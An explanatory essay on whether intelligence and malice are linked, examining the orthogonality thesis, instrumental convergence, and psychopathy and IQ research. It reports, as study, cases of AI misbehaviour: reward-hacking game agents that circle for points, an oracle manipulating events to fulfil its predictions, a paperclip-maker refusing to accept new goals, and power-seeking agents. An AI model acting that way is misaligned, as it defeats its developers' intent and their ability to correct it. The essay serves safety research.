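# Are intelligence and malice linked? Psychopaths, Einstein and the orthogonality thesis

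## What does it mean to say that intelligence and malice are linked?

People who debate the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often argue about how intelligence affects motives, using humans as examples. Some cite clever psychopaths, who are intelligent without being good. Others cite Albert Einstein, who was brilliant but held no political power, as a sign that intelligent minds do not seek power.

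People usually cite psychopaths and Einstein on opposite sides of the debate, but the two examples are compatible. Intelligent psychopaths count against the view that intelligence makes people good, while Einstein counts against the view that it makes them want to dominate, and both views could be wrong. Going further requires defining "intelligence", "goal" and "malice", because each word covers several things that can occur without one another.

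### Intelligence, IQ and wisdom

In the AI debate, "intelligence" usually has a narrow sense. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any ultimate aim. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) drew on what dozens of existing definitions had in common to define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Neither definition specifies which goals, so a burglar and a locksmith who both plan well are both intelligent in this sense.

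Bostrom deliberately uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at planning. He illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains as anyone would, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner and therefore intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

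An IQ, by contrast, is a person's standing in a group. The original formula divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern tests fit scores to a bell curve with an average of 100. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average, is usually 15 in the United States. Legg and Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that such a ranking suits machines badly, because some machines outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the comparison group changes whenever the technology improves.

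IQ is not arbitrary, though. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, review a century of results showing that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on all the others. A single general factor accounts for about 40% of the differences in scores. They also warn that the tests miss a good deal, including some cognitive differences between people. Psychologists disagree about whether "intelligence" should include what the tests miss. Fair and Fasko (2025), in *Intelligence and Moral Development*, describe both broad definitions, which include rational thought and the effective use of resources, and the view of the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who would reserve the word for the abilities that tests measure. The choice matters because much of the research on people uses test scores, and those results are evidence about means-ends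 skill only to the extent that the scores correlate with it.

Wisdom involves more than skill at planning. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a paper on how to govern AI systems, says that an intelligent agent accepts its goal and pursues it well, while a wise one also questions it. The psychologists Glück and Weststrate (2022) propose in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* that knowledge and self-reflection lead to wise conduct only in people who also have an open, exploring attitude, concern for others and some control of their emotions. *The Intelligent Attitude*, which compares models of wisdom with models of intelligence, describes a theory in which wisdom involves seeking a common good. Definitions like these come close to ruling out a wise sadist, so the harmlessness of wise people is not evidence about what intelligence does.

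Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, hold that general intelligence includes the ability to question one's goals. People reflect on their goals and sometimes drop them; someone who grew up devoted to counting grains of sand could decide it wasn't worth doing. A machine with the same kind of general intelligence, but more of it, should be able to do the same, they argue. Müller and Cannon conclude that the standard argument for AI as a threat to human survival uses "intelligence" in two senses, a general one for the claim that machines will escape control and an instrumental one for the claim that their goals could be anything.

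People who define intelligence more broadly have a point about the word, but a definition cannot make a machine safe. Yudkowsky says in *Orthogonality Thesis* that no such definition changes the machine's behaviour or power. It hardly matters whether philosophers call the machine intelligent if it can carry out engineering on the scale of a solar system.

### Final and instrumental goals

A woman catches a train to get to work, works to earn money, and spends some of the money on music lessons for her daughter because she wants her daughter to be happy. Catching the train is an instrumental goal, which means she wants it because it helps her get something else. On days when she can work from home, she no longer wants to catch the train. Her daughter's happiness is a final goal, which she wants for its own sake. The chain has to end in one or more final goals.

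Everyone else on the platform wants the same train, though their final goals may have nothing in common with hers. An observer who knew nothing about these people could still predict that most of them would try to board.

Means-ends skill affects how people pursue their goals. A cleverer commuter, for example, finds a faster route. The dispute is about whether being cleverer would also change what she ultimately wants.

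### Malice, indifference and the wish to dominate

Malice is wanting others to be harmed. Indifference is neither wanting the harm nor giving it any weight. A dominance drive is a wish to control or outrank others for its own sake. Any of these can do damage without the other two. The writer of an anonymous hate letter may have no wish to control the person who receives it. A factory owner who lets waste run into a river may not want to harm or control the people downstream. A man who must always be in charge may be fond of the people he orders about, but ruin their business because he cannot bear to take advice.

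Questionnaires for unpleasant personality traits measure some of these differences. *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes to approximate the common core* (Horsten, Moshagen and Hilbig, 2023) used sixteen such traits. Its sadism scale includes the statement "Hurting people would be exciting". On the spitefulness scale, people rate whether they would take a punch if somebody they disliked then got two. A spiteful person accepts being hurt in order to hurt someone else, which is good evidence that he wants the harm itself. The self-centredness scale includes "If things I do upset people, it's their problem not mine". A self-centred person would give up nothing either to cause harm or to prevent it.

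A single wrong can involve more than one of these motives. In *A Theory of Evil*, the philosopher Colin McGinn imagines a university administrator who receives a false complaint, motivated by malice and a bad grade, against a distinguished professor. The administrator knows the complaint is false, but she also knows that disciplining the professor will win her political points and help with funding. The complainant wants the professor to suffer. To the administrator, his suffering is a side effect that someone else bears, and nothing in the story suggests she would have minded leaving him alone if that had been equally profitable.

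The wish to dominate is also different from the wish for admiration. *Climbing the Dark Ladder*, a study of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, found that all three are associated with a drive for status. This status was mostly prestige, however, and the paper treats intimidation and conflict as a different strategy for getting status. Both wishes differ from wanting power for a purpose. For example, a candidate may want office only to pass one law, and plan to leave once it has passed.

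In humans, the nastier traits tend to occur together. Horsten and colleagues gave their questionnaires to 1,676 adults in Germany and modelled one factor common to all sixteen traits. They define people high on this factor as pursuing their own advantage while "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking" harm to others. This definition covers both indifference and malice, so we cannot tell from a high score which of the two a person has. The finding is also about people, and nothing in the meaning of the words implies that a machine indifferent to harm would also enjoy it.

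Hardly anyone would dispute that malice requires some minimum level of intelligence. McGinn argues that evil takes a certain level of intellect, since animals do harm but not from evil motives. Bostrom likewise allows that a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold complex motivations. An agent can't want another creature to suffer without some idea that the creature can suffer. But this minimum gives no reason to expect more malice from minds well above it.

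### Four claims that people confuse

With these terms in hand, the loose idea that intelligence and malice are "linked" (or are not) breaks up into at least four claims:

1. Intelligence brings a wish to dominate.
2. Intelligence brings goodness.
3. Intelligence fixes neither.
4. Intelligence gives most agents reasons to gain power, whatever they want.

If a wish to dominate came with intelligence, that wish would be a new final goal. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describes the common fear that programs cleverer than people would impose their own goals on them. He answers that the language models behind today's chatbots have no drive to dominate, because natural selection put such drives into living things, while a language model takes its goals from its users' prompts. Even if he is right about the drive, power might still be useful to a system pursuing a user's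 goal, and Heylighen needs a separate argument, about the limits of computation, to reject that possibility.

The hope that intelligence brings goodness draws on an image of the wise and cultivated person. Bostrom lists traits associated with such a person, including scientific curiosity, benevolent concern for others, humility and a lack of interest in possessions, and warns against assuming that a superintelligent machine would share any of them. Yudkowsky uses "inevitablist" for views on which every sufficiently clever machine must end up with the same final goal, whether that goal is its own survival or the good of all thinking creatures. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis rejects both versions, because it holds that intelligence doesn't determine whether a machine is good or malicious.

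Instrumental convergence is the claim that people and machines with quite different ends could all have reason to gain power as a means to those ends. Bostrom avoids calling such instrumental goals "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, for example, without having a drive to do it. It is less clear how far the claim helps to predict behaviour. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works through the mathematics and finds at least an element of truth in it. But an observer who does not know an agent's final goals often cannot tell which of its options would give it more power, and then the claim doesn't help predict what the agent will do. It is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

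Somebody who says that a superintelligent machine "will want power" may mean that intelligence always brings a wish to dominate, or only that most agents have some reason to gain power. One brilliant man without a wish to dominate is enough to refute the first claim. He is much weaker evidence against the second, which allows for exceptions and for agents having stronger reasons not to seek power. Bostrom believes that intelligence gives most agents a reason to seek power but does not fix their final goals, and these two beliefs are consistent.

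### Possible, correlated, expected

People also confuse claims of three different strengths. One is that a combination, such as great intelligence with cruel aims, is possible. A single case is enough to prove this, however many gentle geniuses there are. The orthogonality thesis is a claim of this kind. Yudkowsky's version begins "there exists at least one possible agent", and Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals "can exist".

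Another claim is that two traits are uncorrelated in some population. Testing this takes a sample, not a single case. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from -1 to 1. At 1, scores on the two traits rise together in a straight line. At -1, one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and at 0 there is no straight-line trend.

Suppose, for illustration, that IQ and a measure of cruelty correlate at -0.2. People with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average, would then score 0.4 standard deviations below average for cruelty (2 × -0.2), on average. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 34 in every 100 of them would still be crueller than the average person, compared with 50 in 100 if there were no correlation. A straight-line prediction from IQ would account for 4% of the variation in cruelty (-0.2 squared). The trend would be real but nearly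 useless for judging an individual.

A small correlation can still matter across a population. Deary and colleagues estimate a correlation of about 0.15 to 0.2 between childhood test scores and later mortality, with higher scorers living longer. In the same research, people who scored 15 points higher in youth typically had a 20–25% lower risk of death and of various illnesses over the following decades.

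Two traits can be related even when their correlation (r) is zero. Take five people with IQs of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 and cruelty scores of 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The correlation is zero, yet anyone who had spotted the pattern could work out each person's cruelty score from their IQ. A correlation also doesn't show that one trait causes the other, since a third factor such as upbringing might affect both. And correlations can differ between groups. A sample of surgeons, who all had to pass hard examinations, could give a very different figure from a sample of the town where they work.

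What we should expect of the systems we build is a further question, and the answer depends on how we build them. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people go too easily from saying that unfriendly AI is possible to saying that it is likely, and blames the word "orthogonal", which many readers take to mean "uncorrelated". It reports two small polls. In one, 14 of 16 people answered that the thesis implies no relationship, or an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and a reader's comment may have swayed the second poll, but the answers suggest that people who use the term disagree about what it claims.

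Developers do not choose a machine's goals at random. The slide from calling a cruel machine possible to calling it likely often relies on picturing a random draw from a huge range of possible goals, almost none of them friendly. The essay argues that intelligence and friendly goals might go together in practice, mainly because nearly all developers want them to and friendly goals may not be much harder to build in than others. Bostrom instead expects that a machine with one simple goal, such as making paperclips, would be easier to build than one with human values. He also says explicitly that the orthogonality thesis does not make it easy to give a machine any particular goal. The possibility of a clever, cruel machine does not support either of these engineering forecasts over the other, but evidence about training methods and the systems they produce could.

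## What does the orthogonality thesis claim, and what supports it?

Bostrom stated the thesis in a 2012 paper: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He qualifies this with "more or less" and "in principle". The axes form a graph, with the two at right angles, and each point represents an agent that could exist without contradiction. One such agent is a superb planner that wants only to calculate the digits of pi forever.

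Müller and Cannon, who accept the thesis only for planning skill, find the graph a useful metaphor but doubt that either goals or intelligence lie along a single line. Their example is chess computers, which all have the same goal but differ greatly in skill. This illustrates the easy half of the thesis, but not the disputed claim that agents with the same great skill could have almost any goal.

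### The exceptions

Bostrom's "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. Complex goals take memory, so a very unintelligent system might not have enough to hold them. An agent also has to connect its goals to its decision-making, or they are not really its goals, and this takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. Some combinations also might not last in a mind that can alter itself. For example, a highly intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might soon make itself stupid.

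The limits on memory and processing matter mainly for simple agents. A thermostat is too simple to have justice as a goal, but these caveats don't rule out a brilliant planner with a crude or cruel goal.

Armstrong goes further and says that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". One of his counterexamples uses a Gödel statement, which is roughly a truth that a particular system of reasoning cannot prove. An agent might want to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become, but each gain in intelligence would change the statement it had to prove. Armstrong excludes such goals, which refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.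 He leaves out lower levels of intelligence because it is always possible to make an agent stupider.

These exclusions barely weaken the thesis, because the goals that worry people, such as making paperclips or hurting an enemy, are simple to state and are not about the agent's own intelligence.

### Hume and Parfit

More intelligent agents learn more about the world, and some of what they learn might change what they want. A machine that fully understood suffering might start wanting to prevent it. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), an essay by the philosopher John Danaher, calls this the motivating belief objection. If certain true beliefs motivate anyone who holds them, and more intelligent agents hold more true beliefs, then a superintelligent agent must have some goals and cannot have others.

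Bostrom's reply begins with the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. For example, two people may both believe that a bridge is about to collapse, but one stays off it because he wants to live, while the other sends a rival across because he wants the rival dead. If Hume was right, learning more would improve a machine's plans without giving it new final goals.

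Philosophers still dispute Hume's theory, and Bostrom does not want the thesis to depend on it. He describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves:

- An agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override any motive that its beliefs produce.
- High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it.
- A system could be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, although its builders could still direct it at any goal.

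Danaher thinks a staunch moral realist, who holds that there are objective moral facts, would reject the idea of an overriding desire and would argue that moral beliefs are the ones most likely to override desires. He finds it harder to fault the suggestion that an intelligent agent might never form the motivating beliefs. An agent needs true beliefs about whatever it has to manipulate, but perhaps not about everything else, and Bostrom only has to show that intelligence does not guarantee the particular beliefs that would motivate it. Danaher has trouble imagining the alien system, partly because it is unclear what would count as its equivalent of a desire.

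The argument that an overriding desire could outweigh a moral belief seems stronger than Danaher allows. Plenty of people sincerely believe they ought to give more to charity but keep spending the money on themselves. The realist has to say either that these people don't really believe it, or that a more intelligent agent could not act against its beliefs in the same way.

A different objection is that a goal like making paperclips is irrational, so a supremely intelligent agent could not have it. Bostrom replies with Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. His indifference may be irrational, but he could still plan well. Similarly, an agent might plan extremely well even if it lacked whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts fully.

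The man is imaginary, so the example shows only that we can describe such a mind without contradiction. Bostrom's reply also makes the thesis less surprising, because it narrows the meaning of "intelligence". Armstrong admits that some philosophers could find the thesis too obvious to need defending, but he defends it because others have argued in print that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally.

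### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong sets aside the dispute about moral realism and asks what kinds of agent could exist or what kinds people could build. He considers an ideal agent first, then machines with human-level ability, then superhuman ones.

His ideal agent is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of a perfect reward-seeker. AIXI receives observations and a numerical reward. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. A program n bits long gets a weight of 1/2ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler explanations count for more. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all these programs by weight.

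This procedure doesn't depend on what the reward is for. If the reward were for curing patients or for making paperclips, AIXI would pursue either goal with the same skill. According to Armstrong, no other agent outperforms it at reaching its goals by more than a constant.

AIXI is imperfect evidence for the thesis. No computer could run it, and even its computable variants need enormous amounts of computing power. Yudkowsky adds that one variant, AIXI-tl, can only have goals about its own sensory input, such as the reward signal, so it would be hard to make it pursue the existence of huge diamonds in the outside world. AIXI is therefore better evidence that an agent can pursue any reward than that it can pursue any state of the world.

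Armstrong extends the argument from AIXI to agents that could run in our universe by imagining an AIXI-like designer that is given a goal and asked for a machine that physics allows. The designer would produce the machine best able to achieve the goal. The designer is impossible, but if its design would work, then such a machine can exist. Anyone who denies this must hold that for some goal, no training or evolution could ever produce an efficient agent, even if a rich society worked on it for a million years. Because Armstrong counts a society as an agent, the critic must also hold that a highly motivated human society could not pursue the goal effectively itself.

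Armstrong's argument makes it hard to believe that whole categories of goals are impossible for intelligent agents, but it doesn't show that every goal is compatible with the same level of intelligence. The designer delivers the best possible machine for making paperclips, but that machine might still be less capable than the best possible machine for curing disease.

Armstrong then turns to human-level AI. Some designs contain a separate utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the builders could replace that rule without changing the planner. Goals are harder to separate from the rest of a neural network or a person, so he suggests other ways to create human-level agents with different goals. A digital copy of a person would have that person's goals, and people include saints and serial killers. Builders could also pair a program designed to value its own survival highly with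 another that punishes it whenever it stops making progress on an assigned task. He also describes an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to frustrate one particular person's plans, even after that person's death. An anti-agent would be malicious in the strict sense, because its goal is the other person's failure.

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable for superhuman AI, because the process of building one might only be able to give it certain goals. The strongest rival view is that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a few goals. He replies that builders who wanted a different goal would try to prevent this, and the rival view implies that they would fail even if they knew it was going to happen. He quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

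He also argues from oracles, superintelligent systems that only answer questions accurately. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal. That AI would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to and choose the one that best served its goal. The two together would be a superintelligent agent with that goal, so a critic of the thesis has to say that oracles are impossible.

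The oracle argument works only if the oracle has no aims of its own that interfere with its answers. Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) lists known ways such proposals fail, including an oracle that manipulates events to make its predictions come true. Armstrong says his results make the thesis more likely for agents we could build but do not "prove" it. For those agents, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains goals extremely little.

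### Paid to make paperclips

An argument by Yudkowsky directly addresses the gap in Armstrong's. Suppose aliens credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out what to do. We would estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for one that produced a lot. We would also remember to eat, and we would do scientific research if it led to more paperclips later. A machine that wants paperclips for their own sake has to answer the same questions. If people could answer them for money, the machine should be able to answer them without being paid.

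Yudkowsky's weak conclusion is that some possible agent pursues paperclips. His strong conclusion is that such an agent doesn't have to be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything. On this view, pursuing a goal is only as hard as finding actions that achieve it. Some goals are impossible for everybody. We couldn't make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, however much we were paid.

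The strong conclusion could be false. Perhaps a machine could go on wanting paperclips only if some defect kept it from noticing how pointless they are. The paid planner, who knows they are pointless, could then outthink it.

Yudkowsky uses an analogy to argue that a clever machine would not abandon its goal. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he would expect taking it to lead to murders. Similarly, a paperclip-maker would refuse to become benevolent because it would expect fewer paperclips as a result. This assumes that the machine judges any change by its present goals. Müller and Cannon point out that people often don't. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, suggests that AI systems may differ from people in this way, and that goals could be independent of intelligence in AI systems even if they are not in humans.

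Critics can also ask whether such arguments prove too much. If there are so many possible minds that some must want paperclips, then some must also believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Yudkowsky concedes that the number of possible minds alone supports only a very weak version of the thesis. The payment argument is better because it has no counterpart for arithmetic. Wanting paperclips would not make a machine worse at building factories, as getting its sums wrong would.

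In comments on Yudkowsky's article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who also takes the danger seriously, objects that 99% is too high a probability for the thesis. They disagree partly about what the thesis requires. Yudkowsky would be satisfied if a paperclip-maker could be, say, 95% as efficient a thinker as any other agent with equal resources. Christiano had taken the thesis to mean that any shortfall would disappear as systems became more sophisticated. But he thinks 99% is much too high even if the paperclip-maker only has to be 50% as efficient, though he would then call the thesis "very likely".

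A modest loss of efficiency would do little to make a machine safe, because a machine half as efficient as it might have been could still be far more capable than any person.

### From "possible" to "likely"

None of these arguments establishes how often intelligence and bad goals would occur together, but readers who take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated" easily mistake the claim that the combination is possible for a claim that it is likely.

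Armstrong's weaker claim, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on goals, could mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or that all of them are about equally likely. This ambiguity can lead readers to slip from the first meaning to the second, but his arguments support only the first. Similarly, the rules of chess allow an enormous number of positions, but most of them would never come up in a game between good players.

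The thesis is sometimes read as a claim about which minds are likely, not just which are possible. The word "orthogonality" and some later uses of it are more to blame for this than the original arguments. Armstrong says that real AI developers will probably aim at a narrow range of goals, and that for them the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Bostrom's phrase "freely vary" suggests the stronger claim, but he goes on to say that he means logical possibility.

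A claim about how likely the combinations are has to say what produces the agents. Taylor offers one way to make it precise, by reading Yudkowsky's strong version as a claim about the length of computer code:

length of agent ≈ length of planner + length of goal + a constant

Suppose programs are drawn at random, and each extra bit of length halves a program's probability, as in AIXI's weighting. If an agent's length is just its planner's length plus its goal's length, the two probabilities multiply, so planners and goals are statistically independent. But if the goal can reuse ten bits of the planner's code, the agent is ten bits shorter and 2¹⁰ (1,024) times more likely. Taylor expects such sharing to be common, because a mind can express some values in concepts it already uses for thinking.

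A practical version of the thesis has to be about the methods people can use to build AI, since nobody builds it by picking programs at random. Yudkowsky suggests two such claims. The first is that these methods are varied enough to produce both AI systems that share our values and systems that don't. The second is that at least one feasible method would let developers choose an advanced system's goal. The first could be true without the second, in which case developers' choices would affect the system's goal but not fully control it.

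### Neither independent nor locked together

Taylor rejects both the strong version of the thesis and its opposite, the view that all goals converge as intelligence rises. Taylor's "obliqueness thesis" holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same ones.

The most intuitive argument for this concerns the concepts an agent uses to express its goals. "Paperclip" is a useful category for people who buy stationery, but a mind that thought about the world in terms of fundamental physics would have to decide which arrangements of atoms counted as paperclips, and the old concept might not settle the question. Taylor compares this with the vertigo some people feel when they learn physics and begin to suspect that free will and morality are fake. Researchers have proposed rules for translating old goals into a new picture of the world, but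 Taylor finds them unsatisfying.

Another argument is that beliefs and values are hard to tell apart. Suppose Anna thinks the chance of rain is 1/3. Carrying an umbrella is worth 4 to her if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, so taking it gains her 2/3 on average (1/3 × 4 − 2/3 × 1). Ben thinks the chance of rain is 1/2, but he cares half as much about what happens when it rains, so his average gain is 1/2 (1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1). If Ben always values outcomes in the rain half as much as Anna does, they will make the same choice every time, and nobody could tell from their choices whether they differ in beliefs or only in values. Taylor reasons that since intelligence changes beliefs, it would be odd if it left values untouched.

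This argument is weaker than it looks, as Taylor partly admits, because a machine may have separate parts for two things that an observer can't separate. Taylor's answer draws on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. For statements that no proof could settle, its estimates are not forced towards one answer, but they shift over time as they become more consistent with one another. If advanced minds work like this, they may have no fixed component we could label "values".

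Taylor's rough guess is that intelligence and values are only 3 degrees away from complete convergence, but she says it is unclear what question that number answers. It is better to treat obliqueness as a reason to doubt that goals stay fixed than as an estimate of how much they move. Taylor also denies that superintelligent machines would necessarily be moral.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, concedes that a highly intelligent machine could exist with the goal of making paperclips, but argues that competition would eliminate it. The machine would have to keep reinterpreting "paperclip" as its understanding of the world changed, while its rivals spent the same effort on becoming more capable. The essay predicts that the winners would value intelligence itself and have no special fondness for humans. But it doesn't estimate how much effort the reinterpretation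 would take, which might be trivial for a machine that can re-engineer a planet. It also concedes that a machine with a stupid goal might need to win only once, if it could then suppress all its rivals.

Heylighen objects on evolutionary grounds. He argues that animals learn what they need to know to survive and flourish, so their intelligence has values built into it. He calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. His argument is a good reason to doubt that anyone could easily give an evolved brain a new goal. It does not show that only a few goals are possible, because creatures with different needs would learn different things.

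### What training shows

Present-day AI gives some evidence about how independent goals and abilities are. Dung points to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a reward that its developers specify. Developers can train a system to excel at maximising more or less any reward, including a pointless one. Game-playing systems have found exploits that let them collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing as intended. If the reward determines the system's goal, then skill and goal vary independently here, much as the thesis suggests.

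Dung notes some limits to the argument. If the reward comes too rarely, the system has nothing to learn from. It is also unclear whether a system could acquire the broad abilities of a superintelligence from just any reward, and the argument may not apply to systems trained in other ways.

Rare rewards are a practical problem. In a comment on the post *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, Taylor discusses systems that learn to play the video game Minecraft. Rewarding a system only for beating the game doesn't work. A system that is also rewarded for exploring and finding resources is much more likely to win, but it learns to pursue other things besides winning. Taylor concludes that reinforcement learning favours some goals over others, and that the thesis fails for almost every particular kind of AI, even if it holds for some possible design.

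*Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a planner able to serve any goal would have to be completely general, which would take more resources than is practical. Real systems save effort by specialising in patterns that recur, so their goals and abilities would be partly linked.

These are good objections to the claim that every goal is equally easy to train, but much weaker objections to the claim that bad goals are possible, since the system going in circles already has a goal nobody wanted.

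### What the thesis rules out

If the thesis is true, intelligence doesn't automatically bring goodness or malice. Yudkowsky uses the thesis to argue that it is possible to build a nice AI, and that an AI whose makers get its goals wrong won't decide to be nice anyway. Fearing an AI just because it is superintelligent is the same kind of mistake as trusting it for that reason.

Recent philosophical papers keep to this modest reading. *Architectural Wisdom* treats the thesis as a claim of logical independence and concludes that developers must build wisdom into a system, because it will not follow from intelligence. Tarsney takes the thesis to mean that training a very capable system does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. He combines this with the idea that most goals would give an agent some reason to seek power. Together, he thinks, they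 suggest that we shouldn't be extremely confident, before deploying a system, that it won't seek power, which is a much weaker claim than that it probably will.

Danaher recommends acting "as if" the thesis were true, because the stakes are high and the philosophical objections are uncertain. This is sensible advice for anyone tempted to rely on a machine's intelligence to make it good, but it doesn't help estimate how likely a bad outcome is.

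Christiano thinks most of the plausible ways for the orthogonality thesis to be false are bad, perhaps very bad. For example, powerful systems might be able to keep only goals about their own sensory input, because those are the only goals that training can supervise properly. Such systems could not then have human values as their goals.

The thesis also leaves open which goals are easy to build into a machine, as Bostrom acknowledges, but he does not think it makes machines unpredictable. If the designers are competent, we can predict that a machine will pursue the goal they gave it. If they made it by copying a human brain, it might inherit that person's motives, though the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Even when we know little about a machine's final goals, we may be able to work out what it would need to achieve almost any goal.

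## Are psychopaths unusually intelligent, and what do the intelligent ones show?

Unlike Parfit's man and the paperclip-maker, psychopaths are real, so people often use them as examples of minds that are capable without being good. Most psychopaths are nothing like the brilliant, cruel one these people usually have in mind. How much this matters depends on what the example is meant to show.

### Hare's checklist and its rivals

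The standard measure of psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare designed to assess prisoners. A trained rater interviews the person, reviews their medical and legal records, and gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 20 items, such as pathological lying and lack of remorse, for a total between 0 and 40. Researchers often call people who score 30 or more psychopaths, but this cutoff is a convention, and some studies use a lower one. The traits seem to vary by degree across the whole population, with no sharp boundary between psychopaths and everyone else.

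The checklist has two factors, each with two facets (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023, *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*). Factor 1 combines an interpersonal facet (manipulation, lying) with an affective one (callousness, shallow emotion). Factor 2 combines an impulsive, irresponsible lifestyle with antisocial behaviour, including crime. A patient embezzler with no feeling for the people he ruins might score the maximum on Factor 1's eight items, but that is only 16 points. To reach 30, he would also need many points for impulsive or antisocial conduct. The typical psychopath by this measure is therefore reckless as well as callous, unlike the callous but careful psychopath in the AI debate.

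Outside prisons, researchers mostly use questionnaires in which people rate statements about themselves. Some copy the checklist's structure, while the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure scores boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Psychologists disagree about whether boldness, which includes social dominance and emotional resilience, has much to do with psychopathy, and about whether criminal acts are part of the condition or a result of it. Both disputes affect the findings on intelligence, because bold people tend to score slightly above average on IQ tests and offenders below average.

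Song and colleagues cite estimates that between 1% and 4.5% of adults are psychopaths, and between 10% and 35% of offenders.

### The brilliant psychopath in the clinic and the cinema

The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley popularised the idea of psychopathy in his 1941 book *The Mask of Sanity*, though researchers still disagreed about how to define it when he died in 1984 (The Marshall Project, 2025). He listed "good intelligence" as one of its features. Michels (2021), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, thinks Cleckley mostly meant a show of intellect rather than high ability. Even if he did mean ability, the book consists of clinical portraits, which can't establish how common high intelligence is among psychopaths because a clinician is likely to write up the patients who made an impression.

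Mètode's *Hannibal Lecter*, a magazine article on myths about psychopathy, credits the 1991 film *The Silence of the Lambs* with fixing the popular image of the psychopath as highly intelligent, calm, arrogant and ruthless. Later films such as *Seven* and *Saw* copied the type. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who wrote *Psychopathy Unmasked*, complained in a University of Chicago podcast that everybody now has associations with the word, which is unfortunate for anyone trying to study psychopathy scientifically.

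Some psychologists held a milder version of the same idea. They described psychopaths as smooth operators who could rise to powerful positions in business or politics, which seemed to imply that they were clever, because complicated deceptions require intelligence. Michels points out that this doesn't follow, because a person can manipulate others constantly and be bad at it.

### What IQ tests find

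*Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) pooled 94 studies from 1965 to 2017 that gave people a standard intelligence test and measured psychopathy or a related disorder. The studies covered 46,784 people, including children, students, psychiatric patients and prisoners. The average of 105 correlations between full IQ and psychopathy was -0.07. On this estimate, someone two standard deviations above average for psychopathy would have an IQ about two points below average (2 × -0.07 × 15 = -2.1).

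Factor 1 had no association with IQ (0.01), while Factor 2 had a small negative one (-0.09). Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues conclude that risky and antisocial behaviour accounts for the overall result. But within Factor 1, the interpersonal facet correlated with IQ at 0.14 and the affective facet at -0.16, so the two may cancel out. Glib and manipulative people would then be slightly cleverer than average, and callous people slightly less clever. The interpersonal correlation only just reached statistical significance, though, and it disappeared for verbal IQ (-0.03), where one would most expect a smooth talker to do well. Boldness correlated with IQ at 0.15, so researchers who count it as part of psychopathy will find cleverer psychopaths than those who don't.

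The studies' results also varied by much more than chance would explain. An earlier draft, Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell's *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (2018), put the number of people behind the 105 correlations at 27,094. It found a correlation of -0.19 in samples of women and no significant one in men. The later version describes its results on such differences as inconsistent, and they probably deserve little weight.

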